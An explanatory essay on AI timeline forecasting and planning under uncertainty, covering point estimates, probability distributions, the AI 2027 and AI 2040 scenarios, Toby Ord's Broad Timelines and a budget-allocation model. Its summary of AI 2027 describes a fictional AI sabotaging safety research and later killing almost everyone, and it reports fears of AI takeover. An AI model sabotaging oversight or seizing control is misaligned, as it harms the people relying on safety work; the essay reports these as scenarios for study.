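# Single dates, probability ranges and triggers: how AI plans handle uncertainty about timelines

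## Dates, ranges and triggers: the ways a plan can say when

An AI *timeline* is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. The levels that matter for planning are high, such as an AI as good as the best human experts at nearly every mental task, or a *superintelligence*, an AI much better than any human at all of them. Governments, AI companies and research groups are planning for such systems without knowing when to expect them, and well-informed people differ by decades. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, puts the full automation of remote work around 2045. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes both in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) and argues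 that there is too little evidence to settle the matter.

The simplest way to handle time in a plan is to use a *point estimate*, a forecast that gives a single date without the range of uncertainty around it. Whether this is wise depends partly on how the date will be used.

### Four kinds of date

The same year can serve different purposes in a plan. It may be a forecast of arrival, a target that a company has set itself, a deadline by which somebody has to act, or a date that policy is meant to bring about.

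A forecast of arrival is a claim that events can prove wrong, so it needs an event as well as a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for *AI 2027* (2025), a dated story of the near future by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. The group forecasts several milestones separately, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines two of them. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's middle estimate was late 2029 for the Automated Coder and December 2030 for the Top-Expert-Dominating AI, so two people could have correctly quoted "Kokotajlo's date" and given dates about a year apart.

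A company's target differs from a forecast because the company controls much of the effort that goes into meeting it. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. A target can stay in place when a forecast changes. In January 2026 the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, relayed a Guardian story that Kokotajlo's group had pushed back its date for autonomous coding. The same article described AI that can do AI research as still a firm goal of the large companies. Planners who treat a target as a neutral forecast may well plan for too early a date, since companies want to impress investors, but those who ignore it overlook the large sums being spent to meet it. Amodei's dates are hard to interpret because he is predicting what his own firm, among others,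 is trying to do.

A planner sets a deadline for action by subtracting the *lead time* from AI's expected arrival date. The lead time is the time between deciding on a response and the response taking effect. If a safety standard takes three years to negotiate and enforce, and the planner expects AI in 2030, negotiations have to start in 2027. If the planner expects AI in 2028, they should have started in 2025. The deadline is therefore at least as uncertain as the forecast, even if the plan states it as a firm date. Arrival may also be the wrong event to count back from. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, separates the date at which a capability exists from the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. The two may fall in different years.

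A date can also be a policy choice. AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (July 2026) is subtitled "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, and it states that it is not a prediction. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040; without their intervention it would have come in 2030. AI Futures Project believes, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. In the summary by the Japanese trade site ITmedia, *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, the two countries agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models, an international consortium holds AI at the level of top human experts through the 2030s, and from 2040 it relaxes the cap if researchers have confirmed that this is safe. If somebody built superintelligence in 2031, that would show that governments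 had not taken the advice, or had taken it and failed, rather than that a forecast about the pace of technology was wrong.

### Why a plan can change its own date

The ten years between 2030 and 2040 in that scenario depend on the assumption that nobody will slow AI down on purpose, which forecasters often make but do not always state. The AI Futures Project was muddled on this point until recently. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted that their supplementary materials had implied they were allowing for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention. In fact they had not thought much about it, and some of them had assumed the opposite. Since August 2026 the project has forecast only what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible. It is not clear whether its earlier forecasts, including the January 2026 one that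 Ord used, were meant to allow for deliberate slowdowns.

A forecast date for superintelligence, unlike the date of an eclipse, can depend on how people respond to it. Suppose a government believes a forecast of 2030 and negotiates a slowdown, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The forecast was not wrong, because it assumed no slowdown and the government deliberately broke that condition. An observer in 2035 could not tell from the absence of superintelligence alone whether the forecasters had erred or the plan had worked. They would have to check whether anyone had slowed down, and by how much.

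### One forecast and the numbers people take from it

Kokotajlo publishes his forecast as a *probability distribution*, which gives a probability to every possible date. It is a good example for explaining the usual summary numbers. The distribution Ord reported in March 2026 is for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Let F(t) be the probability that such an AI has arrived by date t. The *median* is the date when F(t) reaches 50%, which for Kokotajlo was 2030. The *80% interval* runs from the date when F(t) is 10% to the date when it is 90%, and his ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The *mode* is the most likely year, when F(t) rises fastest. His was 2028, though he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

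The most likely year comes early, with nearly three-quarters of the probability still to follow, because the curve is lopsided. The early end of the interval is about three years before the median, while the late end is more than twenty years after it. Statisticians call this shape, with its steep rise on the left and long thin tail on the right, *right skew*. AI timelines tend to have it because arrival cannot happen in the past, which limits how early the forecast can go, and nothing comparable limits how late. A collapse in investment or a war over Taiwan, where the West gets most of its advanced chips, could add years.

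Ord also divided the distribution by American presidential term, which is closer to how a policymaker would use it. The cumulative column is a running total of the probabilities for each term.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The term after, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
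| Any later term | 24% | 100% |

A reader who remembers only one of these numbers can be misled. The peak of the curve is 2028, but Kokotajlo saw a 73% chance that the year would end before anything had happened. The middle of the distribution is 2030, which gives no sense of its width. Ord points out that almost everyone would understand "four years" as something like three to five, when Kokotajlo saw a 10% chance of arrival within about a year and another 10% chance that it would take more than twenty-five. The interval shows the width better, but it omits how the probability is spread between its end points. A reader of "2027 to after 2050" might imagine it spread evenly, when 63% falls before January 2033. There is also a one-in-five chance that the true date lies outside the interval.

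Planning for the most likely presidential term does not help much either. The next presidency has the highest probability, but a plan addressed to it alone would still have a 65% chance of addressing the wrong one. It would also conflict with a plan built on the most likely year, 2028, which falls in the current presidency. Both plans use the same distribution, but the next term lasts four years and the current one has less than three left, so the next term can be more likely overall even though no single year in it is as likely as 2028. Whether a planner uses years or terms can therefore decide which administration the plan is for.

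The table does help with deadlines. A safeguard that takes effect in January 2029 comes too late in 28% of cases, and one that takes effect in January 2033 comes too late in 63%. An official can learn a good deal more from these figures than from "we have until 2030". Ord argues that because the distribution is broad, planners should prepare for all of it.

Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved earlier, by about a year and a half in April 2026 and again that November. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues put the chance of the same milestone before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

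Mixing up mode and median also causes trouble in public discussion. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the authors' mode when they published it, as Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a note they added in November 2025; their medians were somewhat later. When AI Futures Project released new forecasts around the turn of the year, the Washington Post compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. That made the change look larger than it was, because his median had moved to December 2030 from 2028, not 2027.

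### Why step-by-step stories run early

A scenario, in which each event leads to the next and has a date, has another reason to end before the median. A manager planning a project, for example, might list the steps, add up the time each one should take and get four months. If her boss asks when it will be done, though, she answers six, because something always goes wrong. She cannot add the extra two months to the list of steps, because each particular mishap, such as a late supplier or a sick colleague, is unlikely. Her best account of how the work will go therefore ends two months before her best estimate of when it will be finished.

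In a made-up example, a project has two independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking three. One year is both the most likely length of each stage and its median, so a story that follows the most likely course at every step finishes in two years. But the chance that both stages take one year is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6). The project has a 48% chance of taking four years and a 16% chance of taking six, so its median length is four years, twice as long as the story. With five such stages, the chance that every stage takes one year is about 8%.

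The same effect appears in forecasting models. Modellers usually run a model many times with randomly drawn parameters and take the median of the results. They may also run it once with every parameter set to its median. The AI Futures Project reports the two results separately because they can differ significantly.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, described a related problem in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview from August 2026. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who writes down the most likely event for each month will never include anything extraordinary, even though the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. Lifland thought his team had probably included too few. The project analogy is weakest here, because surprises in building work are nearly all delays, while a surprise in AI research may be a breakthrough,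 and a scenario that leaves out breakthroughs will date events too late. Whether a scenario is too early depends on whether delays or breakthroughs are more common. By the group's own grading in August 2026, events were running at roughly 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which fits the pattern of delays. Its November analysis then put one measure, the speed-up that AI itself gives to AI progress, five months ahead of the scenario, based on outside estimates for a single company.

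*AI 2027* also chose its year differently, using Kokotajlo's median at the time writing began. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but the scenario kept 2027 because it was still his mode and because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* admits, changing it would have been annoying. Changing the dates in a detailed story takes a lot of work, and the same is true of a detailed plan.

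### Three approaches

A *single-date plan* schedules its steps around one expected year of arrival, so everyone knows what must be ready and when. A *hedged plan* divides effort among early, middle and late arrival, accepting that some of the work will prepare for a timeline that doesn't happen. A plan built on *triggers* ties each action to an observable condition that the parties have agreed on beforehand, such as a test result, and names no arrival date.

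## The case for building a plan on one date

People who build a plan on one date usually admit that they don't know when very powerful AI will arrive. They argue that a story with dates is easier to check, dispute and act on than a list of possibilities, even if the date is wrong.

The best-known story of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. It is a forecast, and they wrote that they were aiming for accuracy, not recommending anything. But their organisation, the AI Futures Project, later used the same method to test policies, and wrote its own recommendations, *AI 2040*, as a dated story too.

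### Working a policy through on paper

In Lifland's summary of the plot for AXRP, AI systems get steadily better in 2025 and 2026, mostly at coding. By early 2027 the leading American company, called OpenBrain, has almost fully automated its programming, and China steals a copy of its AI. OpenBrain's AI then speeds up the research that improves it, and within about a year it is a superintelligence. The company notices signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and somebody resigns and leaks the evidence to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down, with China a few months behind. In one ending they carry on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everybody. In the other they slow down for a few months, which is enough to prevent this.

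The dates connect these events. China is close behind because of the theft in early 2027, which limits how long the Americans can pause. Without dates, an author could write that the company slows down until its AI is safe, and never ask how long that would take. Lifland said the team tried for a while to write an ending in which safety took longer than two or three months to solve and things still went well, but couldn't come up with international politics that seemed realistic. That failure suggests that anyone who plans to slow down once warning signs appear will probably need a deal with China first, as in *AI 2040*.

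The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* turns this into a general test. It argues that many proposals fail when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. A person who calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly any mental task a human can) may discover that they have no actual steps in mind. A person who recommends retraining workers, because that helped in earlier waves of automation, has to name the jobs those workers will move to once AI can do all office work, and say how long it will be before AI takes the manual jobs too. The paper also quotes the essayist Gwern on the goal of beating China to AGI. People who want to win that race rarely say whether America would use a one-year lead to hack Chinese AI projects, lobby the UN for a ban, or just enjoy the economic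 growth until China catches up.

Legal liability is a harder case because it is a serious policy with serious supporters. The group imagines that Congress made AI developers strictly liable for harm in 2026, then adds that law to the *AI 2027* scenario. In that scenario, OpenBrain is using an AI that makes its research 50 times faster. It isn't sure the AI shares its goals, and its Chinese rival is two months behind. It can keep going and risk losing control of the AI, or shut the AI down and lose its lead. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice. The group accepts that liability could still help if the main danger is criminals misusing AI, since the courts would still be there to enforce it, or if it is one part of a larger package. For modest policies like these, it suggests writing a story in which the policy matters, then asking how far that story departs from the most likely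 one.

The most convincing example comes from the group's own work. The group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outdo human programmers. While writing this down, it realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. It went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to build the technology. It also changed its mind about what people should be working on now.

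The test can only prove so much. The group compares a good scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. The client should insist on seeing one, but shouldn't award the contract just because it exists. A reader objected to another part of the method, which tells authors to ask whether each government in the story is already doing what best serves its interests. The reader doubted that this works with a president like Donald Trump. Real leaders aren't always consistent, so a consistent story can still turn out wrong. If Xi Jinping insulted Trump on television, for example, American policy might change even though American incentives hardly would.

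Some of these lessons don't require choosing a year. Anyone who described the world after AGI in enough detail would run into the problem with retraining, whether AGI came in 2027 or 2047. The verification example depends much more on the date. A planner can work out without dates that the technology has to come before the treaty, but needs them to tell whether there is still time to build it.

The argument from concreteness is a good reason to write at least one dated story, but a weaker reason to write only one, which the AI Futures Project doesn't recommend. It lists "anchoring too much on a particular scenario" as perhaps the biggest risk of the method and says that policies should also work in many other plausible worlds. This is part of why it writes several scenarios with different starting conditions. Anchoring means basing all later estimates on the first one and never properly reconsidering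 it. According to Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020), analysts and planners are more likely to do this when they base their planning on a single scenario. The AI Futures Project adds that people tend to rate an event as more likely if they can easily imagine it, and someone who has spent months writing a story can imagine it very easily.

### Detail at the price of plausibility

Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. A vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific claims to argue with. The team had to decide, for example, what goals their AI would end up with. Lifland recalled giving their choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and thought any other specific choice would have been unlikely too.

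These small probabilities multiply, so if a story contains ten independent details, each with an even chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about one in a thousand. A critic therefore can't refute the approach by pointing to one unlikely event, and a planner shouldn't rely on any single event. But the story doesn't mark which details matter. The AI Futures Project admits that it would be awkward to write that "with 38% probability" the government nationalises AGI, so every sentence sounds equally certain.

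Lifland distinguished details of this kind from a few large questions, such as whether the AI is misaligned (has goals that its makers did not intend) and how far the government gets involved. On the large questions, the team tried to write what it thought most likely. The year was one of them, but the team was no longer sure that it had written what it believed.

The team also hoped that a story would affect people more than an argument. Lifland said that the danger "feels more pressing or real" in a scenario, and that people are more likely to read one to the end. Many people did read the team's scenario, as he pointed out, but it is much harder to show that they did anything differently afterwards.

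### How *AI 2027* got its year

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since December 2022, according to a history of its forecasts the AI Futures Project compiled in early 2026. But when work on the scenario began in January 2024, Lifland, who wrote the first draft, had a median of 2038.

Kokotajlo moved his forecast to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. He did so mainly because of an argument by Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, about how much AI would still have to learn after mastering the standard coding tests. The team now had a nearly finished story set in a year that none of them regarded as the midpoint. It disclosed the change in a footnote.

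Lifland told AXRP that the team could adjust its figures for computing power late in the process without changing much else. The year was harder to change, because the theft, the leak and the vote depend on each other's timing.

That dependence makes *AI 2027* useful for testing policies, but it also means that changing the year requires reworking the rest. The five people revising it had complete control of the document. A government that had tied budgets, laws and a treaty to 2027 would find the date much harder to change.

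### Publishing the most likely year

The main objection came eight days after publication, in Randaly's LessWrong post *Comments on "AI 2027"* (2025). Randaly pointed out that the supporting research gave medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033 for the first big milestone, an AI that outperforms human programmers. If those medians were right, 2027 would pass quietly and the warning would be "falsified immediately before it is needed", so people would stop listening just as the danger arrived. Randaly accepted that forecasters face a trade-off, since precise forecasts get attention and motivate people to act, while forecasts that stress uncertainty protect the forecaster's credibility and encourage strategies that work in many circumstances. But Randaly saw no reason to tell a precise story that its authors didn't believe.

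Lifland replied that two of those three medians belonged to people who hadn't written the scenario. All the authors thought 2027 was roughly the most likely single year, and all gave at least a 20% chance that the milestone would arrive by then. Kokotajlo gave it nearly 50%. Lifland thought it unclear whether a median is a better choice than a mode with that much probability. He acknowledged that the work of rewriting had been a factor, sympathised with the worry about losing credibility, and thought it plausible that the team should have made the story longer. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that a precise story can be valuable even if its year is wrong, because its mechanisms can be reused in other hypothetical cases.

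Lifland's defence works better for Kokotajlo than for the rest of the team. Kokotajlo put the chance at nearly 50% by the end of 2027, so it is hard to call the year misleading. At 20%, 2027 may still be the most likely year and very important to prepare for, but a plan that assumes that date has about a four-in-five chance of being wrong.

The dispute is also about how readers would interpret the title, and here the evidence favours Randaly. Lifland pointed to the caveats throughout the text, and Randaly agreed to call the forecast precise instead of confident, but many readers missed the caveats. A member of the team had to explain in the comments on *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptical LessWrong post, that the authors also expected AI to take longer than 2027. Even after the authors added a clarifying note in November 2025, several newspapers implied that they had been confident.

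Randaly's larger prediction, that people will ignore the warning once the year has passed, can't be checked until 2028.

### Marking the predictions

A dated story can also be graded later. The foreword to *AI 2027* says that concrete predictions would make it possible to see, years later, who had been right. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) began this grading in February 2026 with *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each measurable prediction, they estimated the pace of progress relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule. The overall pace was about 65%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

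| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |

The 65% figure is less solid than it looks. Lifland and Kokotajlo got it by grouping related predictions together. When they averaged the individual predictions, the result was 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%, though they considered this a worse measure. For the predicted length of programming task that an AI can complete reliably, progress was slightly ahead of the intended curve but at 66% of the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

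They used the grade to work out new dates. In the scenario, the step from fully automated programming to superintelligence happens during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. By July 2026, a preliminary analysis with more data put the pace at about 75%. Without the allowance for slower growth, the step would then run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028, about half a year earlier at the end than the equivalent estimate at 65%.

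The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the first grade rested on the wrong things. It said the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up AI research, and on that measure the team had given itself only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the team had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025, so the whole line had shifted down, but its slope was about what the team had expected. Lifland added that nobody can observe the speedup directly, so their figure was an educated guess.

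A commenter made a more basic complaint, that *AI 2027* is two stories. In the first, things go on fairly normally until early 2027. In the second, AI suddenly takes over most office work. The first could come true in every detail without making the second any more likely. This seems mostly right to me as a criticism of what a planner can learn from a score of 65% or 75%, since the planner cares about the second story and all the scores so far are for the first.

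Lifland thought that some evidence would separate the two views before the leap, though it would take care to interpret.

### Nineteen months of revisions

The group kept forecasting after publication, but its median forecasts can be compared only when they are for the same milestone. In 2025 it used the Superhuman Coder, roughly an AI that does the programming in AI research better, faster and more cheaply than the best human engineers. It later switched to the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would give up its human programmers to keep. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The last milestone is the Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is what the group now means by AGI.

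| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder | April 2025 | Early 2028 | 2030 |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
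| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The April 2026 figures in the last row apply the shift of about a year and a half reported by the AI Futures Project. For November 2026, the team gave no median for that milestone, only the 35% to 65% chance that it would arrive before 2028.

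During 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later, Kokotajlo because he thought events were running somewhat slower than the scenario, and Lifland because he had corrected errors in the team's model. In early 2026 they moved their dates earlier again. The AI Futures Project explained in April that AI had improved at programming faster than the project had expected, and that tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code were selling extremely well. The change was also partly a judgement about a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, which impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of what AI must do before it can replace programmers, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year.

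By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, back in the title year of AI 2027. His colleagues disagreed, though they had the same evidence and used the same model. Lifland and colleagues reported 80% intervals that ended in April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Brendan Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. Anyone planning around the group's date would first have had to decide whose date to use.

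Then, on 10 November, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slowed things down much. Their biggest reason was a report by the testing organisation METR on AI research at Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI was already making AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it had historically been. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The speed-up put reality ahead of the scenario, which in February had scored worst on a closely related measure.

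The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that there might be errors and that their explanations of the model's failure were preliminary. Their methods gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. The model may also have been fine and METR's estimate too high, since METR would not have been surprised by a considerably smaller acceleration.

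thezvi replied eight days later that the move towards earlier dates was right but that some people were overdoing it. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility. He also thought the forecasters should have moved months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own pace all along. Because progress feeds on itself, he argued, small differences in how fast it accelerates can lead to very different dates. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was more alarmed. By thezvi's account, he thought that AI might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause.

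For a planner, the effect of these changes on deadlines matters more than their size. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to prepare and the planner follows Kokotajlo's median for the Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In January 2026 the median was December 2030, so the work had to start by December 2027, almost two years later. The safeguard still took three years in November, but arrival before 2028 was by then about as likely as not, so the work should have started around the end of 2024, almost two years earlier.

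Someone who picked 2027 in April 2025 and ignored every revision since would now be in a better position than that planner. This is the best argument for a fixed date, but it is partly luck, because the same stubbornness would have looked like a mistake if AI had slowed down in 2026. The November surprise also counts against probability distributions, not only single dates. The model that gave the speed-up less than a 4% chance produced a full distribution, and a planner who had divided their effort according to it would also have put too little into the early years.

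## The case for planning across the whole range of dates

Anyone who prepares for many possible dates will put some effort into dates that turn out to be wrong. Toby Ord accepts this in *Broad Timelines*, the essay that reported Kokotajlo's distribution, because he thinks planning for a single year does less good on average.

Ord writes about *transformative AI*, meaning AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold because it marks a deadline. Work can affect how things go if it pays off before then, but events will probably disrupt work that pays off later. Some readers complained that the definition is vague, since AI might become able to take over years before or after it doubles the pace of science. Ord replied that a precise definition would be less useful to planners, who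 only want to know how long is left. A forecaster asked when AI could do 99% of remote jobs, for example, will worry about the last 1%, such as jobs that stay human for legal reasons.

### Why the forecast should be wide

Ord starts from the fact that well-informed people have long disagreed about the date. If two equally good experts disagree, each should expect the other to be nearer the truth about half the time. Someone who gives a narrow range is therefore treating most of their peers as wrong. An AI researcher also understands how the systems work, while an economist knows how earlier waves of automation went, so neither is in a good position to dismiss the other.

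Individual forecasts are also wide. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an August 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, Ord gave Kokotajlo's latest 80% interval as nine months to 14 years. The late end is almost twenty times as far away as the early end, even though Kokotajlo is one of the most confident forecasters of early AI. Ord also recalled that Epoch AI had summarised about ten forecasting methods, all with 80% intervals more than 50 years long, and that a survey of over 2,000 AI researchers had a combined interval of four years to more than a century. Ord's own interval is three to a hundred years, with a median of 2038.

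Wiblin wondered how seriously to take the late part of these forecasts. The AI Futures Project has spent much more time modelling fast progress than slow progress, so its long tail may be little more than an allowance for the unexpected. The tail may also combine causes that call for different plans. There is time for patient research if AI arrives late because it needs far more computing power than expected, but research would help little if the delay came from a war that destroyed civilisation.

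Ord doubted that forecasters were thinking much about war. He was more annoyed that many of them predict when AI *could* exist instead of when it *will*. Wiblin defended "could" because society needs to have decided what to do by the time the technology is possible. Ord replied with a case in which governments agree to hold off and there is no transformative AI in 2035. A safety researcher who had ignored that possibility would have spent the years until then making small improvements to current methods, despite having time to invent better ones. Ord seems right for anyone dividing effort between earlier and later years. His point also means that a planner who relies on the AI Futures Project's newer figures, which leave out deliberate slowdowns, will put too little into the later years.

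The weak point in the argument from disagreement is its assumption that the experts' errors are independent. Ord notes that the average forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a prediction website, fell from about 50 years away to about five in five years. He also cites an essay in which Helen Toner observed that people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, which used to count as short. When nearly everyone revises in the same direction, they were probably making the same mistake, and averaging their views wouldn't have removed it. This is a reason to make the range even wider and to expect to revise it.

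### Acting before the uncertainty clears

Ord worries that a minister who hears that nobody knows when AI will come might treat any date the experts find credible as equally good, and pick the most convenient one. Ord compares this to a mayor whose town sits beside a volcano. Some experts say it could erupt within a year, and others say it will take ten years or more. The mayor shouldn't plan for ten years just because some experts said ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them.

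The minister might also decide to wait until the forecast is clearer. Ord thinks the forecast will stay unclear until AI is almost here, when only crude responses will still be possible. This may be too strong, since forecasts moved a long way in November 2026, but that was too late for a safeguard that takes three years to put in place. Waiting is reasonable only for responses that need less time than the warning is likely to give.

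Ord would give early arrival more attention than its probability alone justifies, because people will be least prepared if AI comes soon. He thinks that governments, universities and civil society give it far too little. He is less sure about people who already work on AI safety, and suspects that some are betting on early AI rather than just hedging against it. He told 80,000 Hours that he was frustrated by the claim that everybody should work only on things that will make a difference within 12 months. Wiblin hadn't heard anyone make so strong a claim, and guessed that people who say such things are exasperated by how slowly governments move. Ord accepted that the exaggeration might be a useful nudge, and said that ignoring early AI is the much bigger mistake.

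It is hard to check whether the safety field is betting or hedging, because nobody has a full list of what it works on. One reader of the essay argued that the field wasn't even hedging properly, because the many people who study problems other than how to give AI the right goals almost never discuss in their reports how those problems could be solved if AI came soon.

### What more time would allow

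If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the American president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be much the same as today. Ord describes a very different 2035. An investment bubble may have burst and destroyed today's leading AI companies. Under American export controls on chips, China would have had 13 years to build its own chip industry. Unemployment might be so high that politicians could win votes by slowing AI down, even with badly designed laws. Ord also expects that by then national or international projects would be more likely than companies to lead the field. He thinks the public tolerates private firms trying to build something more powerful than humanity mainly because hardly anyone has believed they would succeed.

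A plan that consists of influencing today's companies and today's White House is therefore a bet on an early date, even if it doesn't state one. Ord would be less willing to compromise his principles to please whoever is currently in charge, because they may not be in charge when it matters. The date can also change whether a project is worth doing. Trying to build a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if there are two years left, but it could be the most important project of all if there are ten.

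More time also helps projects that start slowly and grow. Ord lists founding a research field, building a movement, finishing a PhD and rising through a government department. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income to effective charities and now has more than 10,000 members. About ten years ago, Ord had to ask what "AI governance" meant when Allan Dafoe, a founder of the field, first mentioned it to him. Governments around the world now want advice from the people who started early. These examples are persuasive, but both are successes, and one is Ord's own. Most new organisations don't grow like this, so a person choosing a slow project should consider the average outcome, including the failures.

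Ord's clearest example is writing a book. He allows about five years for a book to make a difference, including planning, getting a contract, writing, about a year at the publisher and another year or so for people to read it. After *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on the risk of human extinction, he assumed he didn't have time for another. He now thinks he gave that concern too much weight. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book might arrive too late but would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

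The same reasoning applies to any slow project that would be worthless if AI arrived first. If the chance of that is F, the project's expected value is 1 − F times its full value, so it beats a quick alternative if its full value is more than 1/(1 − F) times as high. The project has to be 1.25 times as good at Ord's 20%, and twice as good at 50%, which is roughly what Kokotajlo's forecast implied for a book begun when the essay came out. A project with ten times the impact is worth choosing on either forecast, but one that is 50% better is worth choosing only on Ord's.

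Ord acknowledges that this leaves out another reason to hurry. Fewer people work on AI safety now than will later, so direct work now is worth more, and this sometimes matters more than the risk of being late. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time.

### Dividing a budget

Ord doesn't say how much effort each period should get. A simple model can produce an allocation, though its weights are illustrative and nobody has measured them.

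Divide a budget of 1 among the four periods in the table of presidential terms. Let p be the chance that AI arrives in a given period, x the share of the budget aimed at that period, and w its *leverage*, meaning how much good a unit of effort does there compared with the other periods. Assume that effort aimed at a period pays off only if AI arrives in that period. Assume also that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good. This is a common way to represent people doing the most useful things first. The planner wants to maximise the sum, over all four periods, of

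p × w × ln(x)

A little extra effort in a period adds p × w / x per unit of effort. If this value were higher in one period than in another, the planner could do better by moving some of the budget to the period with the higher value. The best split therefore makes it equal across all periods, so each period's share of the budget is proportional to p × w, its probability times its leverage.

With equal leverage, the shares equal the probabilities. If effort for the current term is worth three times as much, its weight rises from 0.28 to 0.84 and the total from 1 to 1.56, so its share becomes 0.84/1.56, or 54%.

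| Period | Equal leverage | Current term worth three times as much | The same, with slower diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 54% | 78% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | 22% | 14% |
| The term after, to January 2037 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Any later term | 24% | 15% | 6% |

Although the next term is the most likely, a planner who thinks early work is more than about 2.6 times as valuable should still put more than half of the budget into the current term. This is a numerical example of Ord's hedge.

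If leverage is equal, a planner who puts 97% of the money into the most likely period, the next term, and 1% into each of the others does only as much expected good as a well-divided plan with 19% of the money. (A full 100% would make the model break down, because a period with no effort counts as infinitely bad.) Smaller mistakes waste much less. A planner who ignored the probabilities and gave each period a quarter would do as well as one with 95% of the money and the ideal split. Treating the current term as three times as valuable when it isn't, or as equally valuable when it is worth three times as much, wastes about 13% or 14%. A planner therefore doesn't need exact probabilities, but does need to avoid leaving any likely period with almost no money.

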